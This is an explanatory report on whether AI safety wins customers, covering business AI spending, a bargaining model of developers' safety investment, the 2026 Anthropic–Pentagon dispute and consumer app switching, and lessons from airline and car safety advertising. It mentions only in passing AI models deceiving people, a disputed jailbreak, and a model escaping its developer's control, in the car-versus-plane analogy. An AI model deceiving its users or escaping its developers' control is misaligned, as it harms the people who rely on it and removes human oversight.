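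Kharazian found that customer support made up 13.3% of the business AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June. Engineering teams made up 72%. Kharazian expects companies to use cheaper, faster models for customer support than the top models they buy for engineering. If that is right, businesses will be economizing where an embarrassing answer is most public.

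Some customers do give security as their main reason for choosing a developer. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. This is probably the best evidence for the sales argument, because the customers asked for it themselves and Salesforce had to make some effort to oblige them. Both industries handle confidential records under strict rules, and a leak would harm them badly.

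For many other companies, safety seems to work as a minimum standard. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), a survey by another venture capital firm, Madrona, asked why AI trials don't lead to real use. The most common reason was difficulty connecting the AI to the company's other systems, followed by security, privacy and compliance requirements. "Didn't work as promised" came sixth. A supplier that can't satisfy the security team doesn't get the contract. But once several suppliers have satisfied it, being even safer may not help much, and the buyer compares them on price and performance.

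*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey from Andreessen Horowitz, found that security and cost had both become more important relative to accuracy when companies chose a model. One executive said that all the models now performed "well enough" for most tasks, so price mattered more. Price would also matter more if every leading developer met the same security standard.

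Trust has also been rising for the leading developers as a group. About 80% of the large companies in the 2026 survey were comfortable getting models directly from the developers, compared with about 40% in March 2024. This increase helps OpenAI as much as Anthropic, and it's the reverse of the spillover that follows an accident. A developer that handles its customers' data well for two years may be persuading them to trust its rivals too.

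Cloud availability and price make it even harder to tell how much safety affects customers' choices. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and offers Claude through its cloud, the largest in the world, so companies that already keep their data there can easily start using Claude. Kahn found that this had helped Anthropic win customers, including the design software company Figma. Figma's head of AI products said the company chose Claude for one product because Claude's code was consistently impressive, and it kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for others.

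Claude has also cost considerably more than its rivals, and businesses have paid. Kahn's explanation is that most companies would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks, which would make Claude's higher price weak evidence of a safety premium. The premium for closed models in general is larger. Their average price is about $0.70 per million tokens, compared with $0.13 for models that anyone can download, according to 岳. Large companies told Wang and colleagues that they preferred closed models partly for data security, and also because of the pace of improvement and a shortage of in-house AI staff. Some of that premium may therefore pay for security, though it goes to every closed developer and not specifically to the safest.

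xAI's continued growth after the Grok scandal is awkward for the view that businesses punish carelessness. In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses on Ramp paid the company, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, while Anthropic gained 1.1 points and OpenAI's share held steady. Kharazian credits xAI's growth to its coding product, a popular agent and its huge supply of computing power. Ninety-four percent of these businesses still don't pay xAI, and some of them may have ruled it out because of the scandal, but plenty of others evidently didn't.

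Anthropic has talked about safety more than any other developer and has grown faster than almost all of them, but its safety message can't by itself explain the sudden jump in its share of the business market. The message has hardly changed since the company began, and the jump came when it released better models. The message may still have helped Anthropic get onto shortlists, as it seems to have done at nCino, where the better model then won the contract. In that case safety and capability would both have been necessary, and a survey limited to one reason per customer couldn't separate their effects.

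The definitions of safety and capability also overlap. Anthropic counts following instructions and not inventing facts as safety, while others count them as capability. If a bank pays extra for a model with these traits, Anthropic can cite the sale as evidence that customers pay for safety, even though Menlo would attribute it to capability. A better study would ask purchasing managers to choose between pairs of imaginary suppliers whose prices, coding scores and safety records varied independently, which none of these surveys did.

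Customers who would prefer a safer supplier may also find it hard to switch. Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey found that switching had become harder as companies built multi-step agents, because replacing the model at one step can disrupt every later step. One executive described pages of instructions tuned for OpenAI's models. The difficulty of switching may partly explain the calm after the summer of 2026, and it means a reputation for safety probably matters most when a company first chooses a supplier for a job.

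### How a developer could charge for safety

Even if businesses want fewer accidents, a developer may not earn enough from that demand to make its AI as safe as it should be. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a single developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer loses nothing directly.

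The model has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for travelers.

An agency's cost for each sale is

cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *n* is the amount of training data the developer used and *k* is the amount the agency added. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, and *b* measures how much poor training adds to it. The exponent *β* sets how fast accidents fall as the data grow. The developer's data are general, so they help a travel agency less than its own data do, and *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, captures this. With *ρ* at 0.5, 100 of the developer's examples do as much good as 10 of the agency's.

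Each agency has a target level of safety, beyond which more training would cost the agency more than the accidents it prevents. If the developer's training falls short of the target, the agency makes up the difference. Otherwise it adds nothing. Either way, a safer AI from the developer saves the agency money, on its own training or on accidents. The developer knows this when it bargains with the agency, so it can ask for part of the saving in its fee and profit from safety even though it never pays for an accident.

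But the developer gets only part of the saving. Suppose extra training would cost the developer $200,000 and save each of three agencies $100,000 of work. The total saving would be $300,000, leaving the four companies together $100,000 ahead. If the developer and the agencies have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the developer collects half the saving, or $150,000. It would lose $50,000, so it doesn't do the training.

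With a flat fee, and as long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the developer's best choice is

*n* = (*φmρr*)^(1/(1−*ρ*))

where *φ* is its share of bargaining power, *m* is the number of agencies, and *r* is what a training example costs an agency divided by what it costs the developer. The best amount for the industry as a whole is given by the same formula without *φ*. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one-half, the developer does only a quarter of the training that would be best for everyone. Charging by the token, as developers usually do for API access, makes the shortfall worse, because in Tsoy's model the developer then keeps a smaller part of the benefit.

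The agencies would gain if they jointly paid for more training. They don't, because each bargains alone, after the developer has already decided how much training to do. Travelers are no worse off in this case, since every agency adds enough safety of its own to reach the same target, but the industry pays more than it needs to for that level of safety.

Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business from the others. Because each agency ignores what its rivals lose, agencies generally aim for more safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. If there are enough agencies, the developer may find it worthwhile to do all the training itself, and it could then do either too little or too much by that measure. Tsoy therefore finds that the developer *may* underinvest, and how likely that is depends on how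 many customers it has, how hard they compete and how well it bargains.

Frontier developers compete with each other, but the main model has only one developer. Tsoy sketches a version with several and concludes that the amount of safety training would stay the same while fees fell, as long as customers can't switch too easily. A rival's offer gives each agency a better alternative, which lowers the fee by the same amount however much safety training the developer has done. Price competition therefore doesn't destroy the incentive for safety in this sketch, but the result may not hold in general. The agencies pair up with developers before anyone has decided how much safety training to do, so a developer can't win customers from a competitor by being safer, which is what Anthropic hopes to do. The sketch also assumes that an accident at one developer has no effect on the others.

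The model also assumes that agencies can tell how much training the developer has done. If they can't, the developer would have trouble charging for training and so has less reason to do it. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and models only everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer as training data grow.

### Which kinds of safety does a business have reason to buy?

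Businesses have the best reason of any customers to pay for reliability and security, but the surveys suggest that many of them choose on other grounds once a supplier is safe enough. A developer could lose a lot of business by falling below that standard but may gain little by far exceeding it, except from customers such as banks and hospitals, for whom a leak would be especially damaging.

Businesses value limits on how a model may be used when those limits protect them from bad publicity. A supermarket doesn't want its shopping assistant to explain how to make a bomb. But it has no commercial reason to care if someone gets the instructions from another company's chatbot, and it won't pay for limits that get in the way of its own work. In the extreme case, Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over such limits.

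Catastrophe prevention is the hardest kind of safety to sell to businesses. Some of the work may also benefit them directly, since research on why models deceive people could make the models more reliable. But other precautions don't improve the product for customers. For example, Anthropic leaves papers about dangerous viruses out of Claude's early training data, according to Kahn, and it's hard to see why an insurance company would pay extra for that.

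The developer's fee doesn't reflect harm to outsiders because the buyer pays only to avoid its own losses. In Tsoy's model, an agency considers only the damage to its reputation and the fines it has to pay. If a mistake costs a traveler $1,000 and the agency $50, the agency will spend up to $50 to prevent it. The developer's fee depends on the agency's saving, so the developer ignores the other $950 as well. Larger fines would bring more of that harm into the fee, and in Tsoy's model they lead to more safety training and lower profits. Which company is liable matters much less, because if a regulator moved part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer would raise its fee to match and do the same amount of training.

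A developer that protects outsiders beyond this point needs a reason other than customer demand. That reason can come from the law or from the company's legal form, such as Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The beliefs of Anthropic's founders have also mattered. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Amodei decided to hold back an early version of Claude for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei still suspected that waiting had been right, but Anthropic had given up the chance to be first and had no customer it could charge for the delay.

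## Do consumers switch developers over safety and ethics?

Consumers can change chatbots much more easily than businesses can. Most pay nothing, and someone annoyed with ChatGPT can delete it and install Claude in a couple of minutes. Many Americans seem to have done this at the end of February 2026, after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed a deal instead.

### The Pentagon dispute

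Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". On February 27, 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

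Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models on its classified network. Altman said the agreement had the same core limits Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* described the two companies' red lines as similar. "Human responsibility" may be looser than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. But few ChatGPT users can have compared the contracts before they reacted to seeing Anthropic refuse and lose its contract and OpenAI replace it the same day.

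A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports that by Monday Altman had admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, criticized Anthropic too. She agreed that language models are too unreliable to control weapons, but said Amodei "caused this mess" because Anthropic had hyped the technology more than anyone.

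### How many people switched?

The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude also reached first place in Apple's US app store, up from 124th a month earlier.

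These percentages compare one day with the day before. A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, which could still be a tiny fraction of its users. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If ChatGPT had 60 million users and Claude 1 million, and 60,000 people deleted ChatGPT on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to 237,000. The extra 177,000 would be only 0.3% of ChatGPT's users, but if half of them moved to Claude, Claude's audience would grow by almost 9% in a day.

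Lee contrasted the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days, but that average is misleading because it can be positive even when uninstalls aren't growing. A number that rises 50% one day and falls by a third the next is back where it started, yet its average daily change is about +8%. If uninstalls had grown 9% every day, they would have multiplied thirteenfold in a month. Daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days, which is a more useful comparison.

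ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. Some of this was probably a normal weekend dip, because the number was down only 2% from the previous week. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates the effect of OpenAI losing 10 million weekly users, about 1% of its audience. If one in twenty had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or around 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in annual revenue it was aiming for.

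Monthly figures from another app-data company, Apptopia, put the boycott in context. They show each app's share of daily users among the leading US chatbot apps:

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

ChatGPT lost about 3.3 percentage points of share in March, the month of the boycott, and about the same in February, when the boycott had barely begun. It had been losing share since the previous summer, mostly to Google's Gemini. Its downloads rose 8% in March, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The boycott therefore made much less difference to ChatGPT than the uninstall figures suggest. But Claude had 167% more daily users in March than in February.

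### Was it about ethics?

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute came to a head. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials aired and stayed in the top ten afterwards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that the commercials raised Claude's daily users by 11%. Paid subscriptions grew fastest from late January through February, so much of that growth came before the boycott.

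In its March report, Apptopia concluded that Claude's success was mostly due to a better product and paid campaigns to get people to install the app, and not necessarily to sympathy for Anthropic. That explanation fits February better than March, when Apptopia's own head of research said the tripling of daily users looked like "a step function, not a trend line". A product that had been improving since January doesn't obviously explain a jump that large just after the dispute.

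Gemini is a rough comparison, because Google had no part in the dispute. Its US downloads rose 9% at the end of February, compared with a usual daily change of about 2%. Some people may have just wanted an alternative to ChatGPT, but Claude's much larger rise suggests that most of its new users came because of something they had heard about Anthropic.

They had heard about more than ethics. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", which probably made the company more appealing to people who dislike him. Some of those boycotting ChatGPT also mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. Many people who had never heard of Claude saw it in the news all weekend. App downloads don't show whether someone objects to autonomous weapons, objects to the president, or is merely curious.

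### Did the new users stay?

Claude led ChatGPT in daily US downloads only from March 1 to 5, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Uninstalls of ChatGPT stayed high for longer, peaking at about 200% above average in the week of March 9 to 15. ChatGPT still passed a billion monthly users worldwide in May.

Claude's audience kept growing for months after the publicity faded. Its US daily users peaked in June, and it had 16.6% of the market in July. By August its share had fallen to 14.4%, its daily users were 12.4% below the peak and its downloads were 57% below March's, according to Apptopia. Its share was still far above December's 1.3%. The later shares cover a slightly different group of apps because Apptopia added Meta AI in the summer.

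This is better than one would expect if people had come only for the protest. Apptopia found that half of occasional AI app users stop using the apps in an ordinary month, so most casual newcomers should have left by June. But Claude was still attracting millions of downloads a month, so new users could have kept the total steady by replacing those who left. Some of the people using Claude in June had presumably never heard of the boycott.

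Retention data follow people more directly. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, found that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25% previously. The data end in August, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026), so the six-month figure covers only people who arrived by around February and leaves out most of those who came in March. ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new users, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by The Next Web, though the gap was closing.

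Many of those who stayed with Claude also kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's consumers on mobile. If many newcomers had joined a lasting boycott of OpenAI, the overlap should have fallen. But the 65.8% may include people who opened the second app only once. When Apptopia counted only apps opened at least five times in a month, 86% of chatbot users had just one.

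Some consumers seem to switch partially, which a count of users would not show. Apptopia compared how long people spent in their old chatbot in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a new one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT afterwards. In the other three combinations it tested, such as Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in the old app afterwards.

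Subscribers moved further. Of the 2,439 people in YipitData's panel paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025, 24.7% were paying only for Claude by the end of June, and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. But they had already chosen Claude before the dispute, so they are not typical of people who joined during it. Their receipts also don't show whether they dropped ChatGPT because of the Pentagon deal or because they preferred Claude's answers.

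### What did the refusal cost Anthropic?

The lost Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion in the year to September 2026, or 74% of revenue, according to the research company Sacra, which puts the total at about $35 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, the contract would have made up less than 0.6% of that total.

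The new consumers may have replaced part of this. Claude had nearly 5 million more US downloads in March than in February. If one in twenty of those extra downloads led to a $20 monthly subscription kept for a year, Anthropic would earn about $60 million. This figure is very rough because it leaves out people who signed up on the website or in other countries, and it includes downloads that may have come from advertising rather than the dispute.

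The supply-chain-risk label could cost Anthropic much more than the contract. It restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and it may worry other companies that do business with the government. Losing just 1% of its revenue from large customers would cost Anthropic about $260 million a year. Ramp's data show no general retreat, since the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose over the summer and autumn, but the loss of a few big contractors might not show up in those figures.

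Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations under separate laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

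On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The legal writer Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, a fairly short record for a prediction. Anthropic was still waiting for an answer when Morse wrote on November 20.

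The dispute may also have damaged Anthropic's broader relationship with the government. In June, the government ordered the company to shut down its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's launch. The stated reason was a disputed jailbreak, so it is unclear whether the February refusal contributed to the order.

### Would an accident have the same effect?

No developer's AI had failed in February, so the dispute gave people a reason to prefer one developer but little reason to give up on chatbots. The number of Americans using chatbot apps each day grew 5% from February to March. In terms of the two-firm model, Anthropic gained customers from switching and lost almost none to spillover. After a rival's accident, it would have to expect losses from spillover as well as gains from switching.

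The choice was also unusually clear, because the two companies appeared to give opposite answers to the same question within hours of each other. After the break-ins of summer 2026, by contrast, both had failures to explain. Many of the people who switched also had a personal stake, since a limit on mass surveillance of Americans protects American users. Safeguards against bioweapons are a public good, so it would be a stretch to conclude that the same people would leave a developer whose safeguards were weak.

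The summer's disclosures provide some evidence of how consumers respond to a failure that doesn't affect them directly. Claude's US daily users fell 7% in August, the month after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins. Other chatbot apps were losing users too, and the category fell 3.4% excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app. But Apptopia's figures imply that Claude had already lost about 6% in July, before the announcement on July 30. If the news put people off, the effect was too small to distinguish from the existing decline.

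## Does advertising safety win customers or frighten them?

Anthropic gained consumers in February 2026 by turning down the Pentagon, but a company can't make news like that whenever it wants customers. The usual way to tell people a product is safer is to advertise. Anthropic tried this in July 2026 with a 90-second television commercial called "There's hope in hard questions", which some viewers thought made AI look terrifying.

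Anthropic's commercial opens on a burning house, followed by photographs of a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of graves in what looks like a national cemetery. Meanwhile, voices ask "Can AI be trusted?" and "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" About halfway through, the questions become more hopeful, and one speaker wonders whether AI could make her "a better teacher and a better mom", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*. STALKR, which did image research for the commercial, describes some of the pictures as "outright provocative" in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) and reports that the commercial ran extensively during the soccer World Cup.

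Anthropic explained its reasons in *Inviting hard questions* (2026). It had surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears, and it saw addressing these as part of its job. It asked the public for more questions and promised to report what it was doing about them, including where it fell short.

Sam Altman wrote on July 13 that he had thought Anthropic's commercial was satire and had kept checking whether it came from a fake account. His mockery is weak evidence because he runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but others had similar complaints. Landymore (2026) objected to the message described in the title of *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Sizov, 2026) reported that one critic was appalled that Anthropic had paired the cemetery with the question about brakes.

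Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, made the commercial argument against advertising safety. A company that keeps bringing up safety reminds people of the danger, and they don't remember which company was careful. They conclude that all AI, including Claude, is dangerous. In the two-firm model, Anthropic would be causing its own spillover even though no one had had an accident.

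Cheerful advertising has critics too. Mother Jones (2026) complained that AI companies, including OpenAI, use the look of independent films to make the technology seem "cozy and helpful". It also criticized Anthropic's earlier "Keep thinking" campaign, which started in September 2025. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) reported that the campaign tried to present Claude as a safe way to solve hard problems. Fast Company Middle East called the choice of tone a Catch-22, since a playful commercial trivializes serious worries and a solemn one looks insincere from a company that is building the technology as fast as it can.

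### Can a frightening commercial still pay?

A developer can profit from a commercial that frightens people away from AI. Suppose firm A has 30 customers and firm B has 40, and A's commercial persuades 5% of B's customers to move to A but scares another 5% of each firm's customers into giving up AI. A gains 2 customers and loses 1.5, so it ends up slightly ahead, while B loses 4. A therefore has no commercial reason to care that the two firms together have lost 3.5 customers.

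The smaller A is, the better this works. If A had only 10 customers, it would still gain 2 and lose just 0.5. In July, Claude had about a sixth of the daily users of the leading US chatbot apps, so most of the users the commercial might have scared off were using rival apps. A market leader could lose many more customers from the same commercial.

There is little evidence on how large either effect was. In July, Claude's consumer audience shrank while its share of business customers grew. Safety advertising may have put off the public and appealed to businesses, but both changes may also have had nothing to do with the commercial, since the consumer audience had peaked in June and the business share had been rising all year.

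After Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February, Claude's percentage gain in daily users was about four times ChatGPT's 2.7%, although OpenAI had advertised too, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%*. Viewers apparently didn't have to enjoy Anthropic's message for it to work. *Anthropic Super Bowl Ad Flop*, a blog post by the software vendor remio, cites data from the advertising research company iSpot that placed Anthropic's spot in the bottom 3% of Super Bowl commercials from the previous five years.

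Those commercials attacked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, so they weren't about safety. The difference matters because OpenAI had chosen to run ads and Anthropic had not, so people who dislike ads in a chatbot have a good reason to try Claude and no reason to give up on chatbots. But someone who has just started to wonder whether anyone can stop AI has less reason to think that switching to Claude will help.

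An experiment could separate the two effects fairly cheaply. Researchers could show the July commercial to a random half of a large sample and something neutral to the other half, then ask everyone which chatbot they would choose and how much they expected to use any chatbot. Anthropic's own surveys show what people worry about, but not how they react when a company raises those worries in a commercial during a soccer match.

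### Do the warnings cause the distrust?

In August, the investor Gavin Baker argued that Dario Amodei's warnings had contributed to a backlash against AI in the United States, especially against data centers, and that Amodei should advocate more positively for his industry (reported in Sizov, 2026, *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*).

Amodei replied on X on August 15. He accepted that AI is unpopular and called this a serious problem, but he blamed a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades. Ordinary people, he wrote, suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of always finding new ways to cheat them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He didn't think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would change their minds. People no longer believe that AI will cure cancer, he wrote, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". In his view, the most accurate criticism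 of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

An OpenAI employee pointed out that the pharmaceutical industry regularly delivers medical advances and is still among the least trusted industries. She thought people would also judge AI companies on prices, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). This is a strong objection to Amodei's remedy but a weaker one to his diagnosis, since people may distrust drug companies for the same long-standing reasons.

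The timing of the change in opinion doesn't fit well with either Baker's or Amodei's explanation. Constantin cited Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to half. Decades-old distrust of companies can explain why people are suspicious, but not, by itself, why they have become more worried about AI in particular. Gioino cited a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI fell after two years of gains. If warnings were the main cause, trust should have been falling in those years too, because AI executives had been warning about catastrophe since at least 2023.

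People may be reacting to what is happening around them. Fast Company Middle East mentioned a report that employers had cited AI as the reason for 43% of US job cuts in May 2026. A worker who has been laid off, or who lives near a data center under construction, can form an opinion of AI without reading an executive's essay. We can't tell from these polls how much of the distrust the warnings caused, because nobody knows what people would have thought without them.

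Distrust also hasn't stopped people from using AI. More than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust it only rarely or sometimes, yet its use keeps growing, Gioino noted. So the backlash Baker describes may hurt developers more through politics than through lost customers. When a town blocks a data center, it raises the price of computing for every developer, including those that didn't frighten the town.

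Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a machine that could wipe out humanity must also be able to do ordinary office work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argued that this would be a very stupid plan. He noted that many AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no stake in those companies are just as worried. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but even a sincere warning can make a product sound impressive or scare customers away.

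### Why airlines stopped talking about safety

Gioino's main evidence comes from airlines. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s US airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, since any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Some airlines have even turned the safety briefing that the law requires before takeoff into entertainment, with short films and songs.

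Airlines did try to address the fear, however. Popp's *Commercial pacification*, which covers the 1920s to the 1970s, describes how the advertising industry treated fear of flying as a marketing problem and designed campaigns to solve it. Airlines kept adding seats and needed new passengers to fill them, but many people were afraid to fly. Advertisers saw the fear as feminine or as a sign of an immature mind. This suggests that they tried to change how people felt about being afraid and avoided mentioning the chance of a crash. OpenAI's cozy commercials seem closer to this tradition than Anthropic's burning house does.

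Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) broke the rule in 1986. Terrorist attacks in Europe and the Middle East had made overseas bookings plunge. In May the airline introduced a security program, developed with Israeli consultants, and promoted it in full-page newspaper ads. It also wanted passengers to help pay for its security through a $5 surcharge, described in the Los Angeles Times' *$5 on Transatlantic Flights*. On September 5, hijackers seized a Pan Am plane in Pakistan.

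In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Gioino reports that Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, believes this disaster finally persuaded the industry to give up the word "safe". Lockerbie may have strengthened the taboo, but the taboo was much older. The day after the 1986 hijacking, Fireman (1986) wrote in the Detroit Free Press that Pan Am's ads had "raised eyebrows" among other airlines, which frowned on discussing safety and security in public.

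Pan Am's story is also a poor test of whether talking about safety scares people, because the airline ran its campaign in response to fears passengers already had. The Holmes Report's *TV docudrama reopens Pan Am's wounds* (1991) describes a television film in which the airline's managers see the security program mainly as a way "to bring back passengers", although the film's producers admitted that parts of it were speculation. It is unclear whether the ads did bring passengers back, since bookings could also have recovered as the attacks faded from the news.

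The larger problem was that Pan Am's security was bad. Two months before the bombing, a government inspector wrote that its operation in Frankfurt, where Flight 103 began, was hanging by "the tenuous threads of luck", according to the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990). The airline had started X-raying bags transferred from other airlines instead of searching them or matching them to passengers, although X-rays can't reliably detect the kind of explosive in the bomb. The commission could not say for certain that stricter procedures would have prevented the attack.

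In May 1989, five months after the bombing, inspectors rated Pan Am, which had advertised its security, "totally unsatisfactory" and the other four US airlines in Frankfurt "good". A passenger who believed Pan Am's ads in 1986 would have learned to distrust the next airline that made such claims, even an honest one. This gives other airlines a reason not to advertise safety, apart from the risk of reminding people of crashes.

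### Why safety sells cars

Car makers once thought that safety didn't sell. In 1956 Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry blamed the campaign. That conclusion was shaky, since Chevrolet often outsold Ford in those years anyway. Volvo, which started fitting three-point seat belts in 1959, later built its reputation on safety, and today most car makers advertise a good crash rating when they get one.

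Car buyers usually worry about other drivers, bad weather or their own mistakes, so an ad that shows a Volvo protecting a family in a collision doesn't suggest that Volvo caused it. But an airline that mentions crashes is talking about its own planes and pilots. Most Americans also can't give up driving, so if an ad makes them nervous they can only choose a different car, whereas an airline passenger in the 1930s could take the train.

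Car buyers can also compare safety without taking the maker's word for it. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s and star ratings since the 1990s, and a research group funded by insurers runs its own tests. When the European program Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, the Rover 100 did very badly, its sales fell and Rover soon stopped making it. The design was already old, so the rating may only have hastened its end. Ratings also change what a safety ad has to do, since Volvo can cite somebody else's score to buyers who already know that cars crash.

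Some kinds of AI safety are like car safety, and others are like plane safety. A business that uses AI expects occasional errors, bears much of their cost and can compare how often different models invent facts. A developer can advertise a low error rate much as Volvo advertises a crash rating. A model escaping its developer's control is more like a plane crash, because the danger comes from the product itself and the customer can't do much about it. The question "Can AI be trusted?" covers both kinds of safety, and pictures of graves make viewers more likely to think of the second.

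Volvo's size may have helped too. It has always been a fairly small company, so it could do well by attracting the minority of buyers who care most about safety, even if its ads didn't appeal to anyone else. Anthropic could do the same among consumers, but less easily among businesses, where it is already one of the two largest suppliers.

### What should a company say after a rival's accident?

After an accident, the danger is already in the news, so a competitor may no longer need to worry about raising it first. It has to decide whether to point out that it is different, stress its own strengths or keep quiet. When GM tried to win Toyota's customers after the 2010 recall, its marketing chief said that "all of our vehicles are safe", although some of them had the same accelerator pedal as Toyota's.

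*How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending* (Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, 2024) examines how competitors' advertising changed after Volkswagen announced a recall of its New Sagitar in China on October 17, 2014. The researchers tracked weekly advertising for 62 competing models in 308 regions, for 16 weeks before the recall and 15 weeks after it, and sorted the ads by whether they emphasized price, quality or the brand. They then looked for a sudden change in spending at the date of the recall. This method, called regression discontinuity in time, assumes that anything else affecting advertising would have changed gradually.

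Competitors cut their total advertising by 50% on average. They spent 71% less on quality ads and 25% more on price ads, and their spending on brand ads didn't change significantly. Fang and colleagues concluded that managers wanted Volkswagen's customers but were afraid to invite comparisons on quality. Makers of the models that Sagitar buyers had also considered were the most cautious, and cut both price and quality ads for those models relative to other competitors. The joint venture that made the Sagitar spent more on quality ads for its other models, presumably because buyers would associate them with the recall anyway.

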